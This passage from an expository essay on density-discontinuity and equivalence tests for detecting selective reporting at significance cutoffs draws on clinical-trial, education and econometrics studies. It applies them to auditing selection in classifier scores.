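| All industry | 2,782 | 0.30 | 2,944 | 0.52 |
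| Smaller companies | 1,450 | 0.20 | 1,520 | 0.032 |
| Ten largest companies | 1,332 | 0.91 | 1,424 | 0.67 |

When Adda and colleagues split the trials by sponsor, only the phase III trials of smaller companies showed a significant jump. They interpret this as a sign that some of these companies withheld results that weren't significant. They tried 56 ways of separating large companies from small ones, and the p-value for the smaller companies' jump was below 0.05 for most of them and never above 0.146. These results are not independent, though, because the 56 definitions divide largely the same data.

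Changing the scale again weakened the result. Treating the p-values as one-sided, which moves the cutoff to 1.64, raised the density test's p-value from 0.032 to 0.076. The test has to fit a different curve on the new scale.

The estimates are also inconsistent. At 1.96, the density rises by 0.166 for the smaller companies and 0.029 for the ten largest. The jump for all industry trials should be the average of these, weighted by the number of results, which is about 0.10. The test on the combined data gives only 0.031, probably because the software chose a different bandwidth. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the two groups' jumps differ by only 1.3 standard errors, so the evidence of a jump among smaller companies is stronger than the evidence that they differ from large ones.

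### A check for a spike

Adda and colleagues next tested whether results clustered just above 1.96. If researchers had adjusted near misses until they barely passed, the density would rise there and fall again a little further on. They found no drop at 2.01 or 2.46. For smaller companies, the density rose by a further 0.056 at 2.01 and 0.177 at 2.46.

The lack of a drop fits withheld results better than adjusted ones, because withholding failures lowers the whole density below the threshold, as in the simulated log with missing answers. The rise at 2.46 is harder to explain, because it is statistically significant and slightly larger than the one at 1.96, although nothing changes for a sponsor at 2.46. A lasting upward shift that began at 1.96 would leave the density continuous at 2.46, though Adda and colleagues take the rise there as confirmation of such a shift.

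Rounding might explain the second rise, since every p-value printed as 0.01 becomes a z-score of 2.58. The fitting window at 2.46 might also extend below 1.96. Either way, 2.46 is a placebo cutoff, and a significant result there makes the result at 1.96 less convincing.

### Phase II as a baseline for phase III

Among industry trials, the share of significant results rose from 48.1% in phase II to 72.1% in phase III. Companies tend to stop testing drugs with poor results, so the drugs that reach phase III are not comparable with those that entered phase II. This makes phase II trials a poor baseline for phase III.

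Adda and colleagues matched trials of the same drug for the same condition and estimated how the chance of continuing to phase III depended on the phase II z-score. They then gave more weight to phase II results with a higher chance of continuing, to predict what phase III results would look like without selective reporting.

| Sponsor | Significant in phase II | Predicted for phase III | Actual in phase III |
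|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller companies | 49.9% | 57.3% | 75.7% |
| Ten largest companies | 46.0% | 64.5% | 67.9% |

Selective continuation explains most of the increase for the largest companies, and the remaining 3.4 percentage points could be due to chance. For smaller companies, it leaves 18.4 points unexplained. In the model, the chance of continuing rises smoothly with the z-score up to 3.29, so continuation increases the number of significant results without creating a jump at 1.96. Best-of-two sampling has a similar effect on classifier scores.

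The prediction assumes that a drug's expected z-score stays the same from one phase to the next. Phase III trials are usually larger, which would tend to raise the z-score of any drug that works. This could explain some of the unexplained results, but the same objection applies to the largest companies, and the prediction is nearly right for them.

### P-values pressed against zero

In some datasets, nearly all the p-values are too small to show anything about a threshold. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues, 2026) covers 291 estimates from 42 studies of how far pupils fell behind during the pandemic. Half of the estimates came from samples of at least 50,000 pupils, and the largest sample had nearly 11 million. With so many pupils, even moderate effects have very large z-scores. The median z-score was 11.0, which corresponds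 to a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻²⁸, and the largest was 1,775. Double-precision arithmetic stores the p-value of any z-score above about 39 as exactly zero.

Researchers often look for p-hacking with a p-curve, the distribution of the significant p-values. An excess just below 0.05 is suspicious. Here the p-curve was uninformative because nearly all the p-values were close to zero.

Using z-scores spreads the results out again but doesn't put more of them near the threshold. A comparison of equal-width bins on either side of −1.96, where a learning loss becomes significant, found no reliable excess on the significant side. A histogram of the z-scores showed a concentration near −1.96, but a histogram of their logarithms did not. Luskova and colleagues note that such a concentration can also arise when many studies have similar sample sizes.

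They therefore asked how strong selection would have to be to overturn the main finding. One of their methods assumes that researchers are more likely to publish a significant learning loss than any other result, by a constant factor. This creates a step at the significance cutoff, like the one that redrawing creates in classifier scores. With a factor of 4, the estimated loss falls from 0.140 to 0.068 standard deviations of pupils' test scores. The factor would have to be 29.6 to reduce the estimate to zero. An auditor could similarly calculate how much selection would be needed to change a conclusion about a classifier, such as whether its pass rate meets a target.

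### Steep densities and jumps

No density test can detect a jump without some assumption about how steep a density without a jump can be. Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, prove a result of this kind for bunching, where a known value such as the cutoff is a mass point. If distributions without bunching can be arbitrarily steep, then for almost any standard test, the chance of detecting real bunching (its power) is no greater than the highest false-positive rate across those distributions (its size).

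This is because a tall, narrow hump in a smooth density can approximate a mass point arbitrarily closely, so a test that usually detects the mass point must also usually reject some smooth density with a narrow enough hump.

Their result has one exception, a test that rejects whenever any score exactly equals the cutoff. With continuous scores, this test would never give a false positive. If one score in a thousand were exactly at the cutoff, it would almost certainly detect the bunching in a sample of 10,000. But rounding can put scores exactly on a cutoff without any selection, so the test is of little use for scores stored in bfloat16 or published to two decimals.

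A jump in the density is even harder to detect because, as Bugni and Canay also noted, a steep enough continuous density can be practically indistinguishable from one with a jump. An older theorem, which Bertanha and Moreira restate, implies that this rules out every test for a jump, including the exact-match test.

The problem disappears if the analyst can limit how steep the density could be. In the redrawing example, a continuous density would need an average relative slope of about 73 per unit to imitate the jump within 0.01 logit units. The actual slope of the unselected logits at the cutoff is −0.51. The analyst can use a baseline sample to check whether slopes near 73 are plausible for a given classifier.

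A single limit is easier to justify for logits than for probabilities. At a probability of 0.99, the sigmoid alone adds a relative slope of about 99 per unit of probability, and this slope grows without bound as the probability approaches 1. An analyst working with probabilities would therefore need a different limit at each cutoff.

### Selection in both directions

Even a perfect baseline sample would show no change when selection in opposite directions cancels out, as in McCrary's example of teachers who move equal numbers of pupils each way.

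Ishihara and Sawada prove that a continuous density can rule out harmful manipulation if any precise manipulation goes in only one direction. They call manipulation harmful if it makes the cases just above the cutoff a misleading comparison for those just below. The density can't show that manipulation was one-sided, so this has to be assumed. For a release filter, the assumption is plausible if everyone who can alter or redraw answers wants them to pass.

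### Showing that a jump is small

Even with one-sided selection and a well-behaved density, a test may have too little data to detect a jump. If the service redraws only one in ten failing answers, the density jumps by about 10%. The logit bins on either side of the cutoff then hold about 86 scores each, so the counts show no obvious sign of selection.

Fitzgerald (2024), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, argues that researchers too often treat a non-significant density test as proof that nothing happened. He proposes an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the jump is large and requires the data to show otherwise. The analyst first chooses the largest ratio that would be negligible in practice, for example 1.5. With θ for the estimated logarithm of the ratio across the cutoff and SE for its standard error, the test at the 5% level succeeds only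 if the whole interval

θ ± 1.645 × SE

lies between −ln 1.5 and ln 1.5. This would rule out both a rise of more than 50% and a fall of more than a third.

Fitzgerald applied the test to 45 cases from 36 published studies. In over 44% of them, the data couldn't rule out a jump larger than this. A researcher would have to treat a 350% jump as negligible to bring that share below 5%.

Such a test needs a large sample, even with simulated scores. With 10,000 unselected logits and a bandwidth of one unit, the standard error of θ is about 0.17, so the equivalence test with a limit of 1.5 would succeed in only about 54% of samples, even though there is no jump. With 100,000 scores and the same bandwidth, an estimate of zero would rule out any rise of more than about 9%, which is just enough to exclude the service that redraws one failing answer in ten.

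Equivalence tests also give developers less reason to supply fewer scores or choose a narrow bandwidth. Both choices make an ordinary density test easier to pass, because a significant result becomes less likely, but in an equivalence test they widen the interval and make it harder to show that the jump is small.
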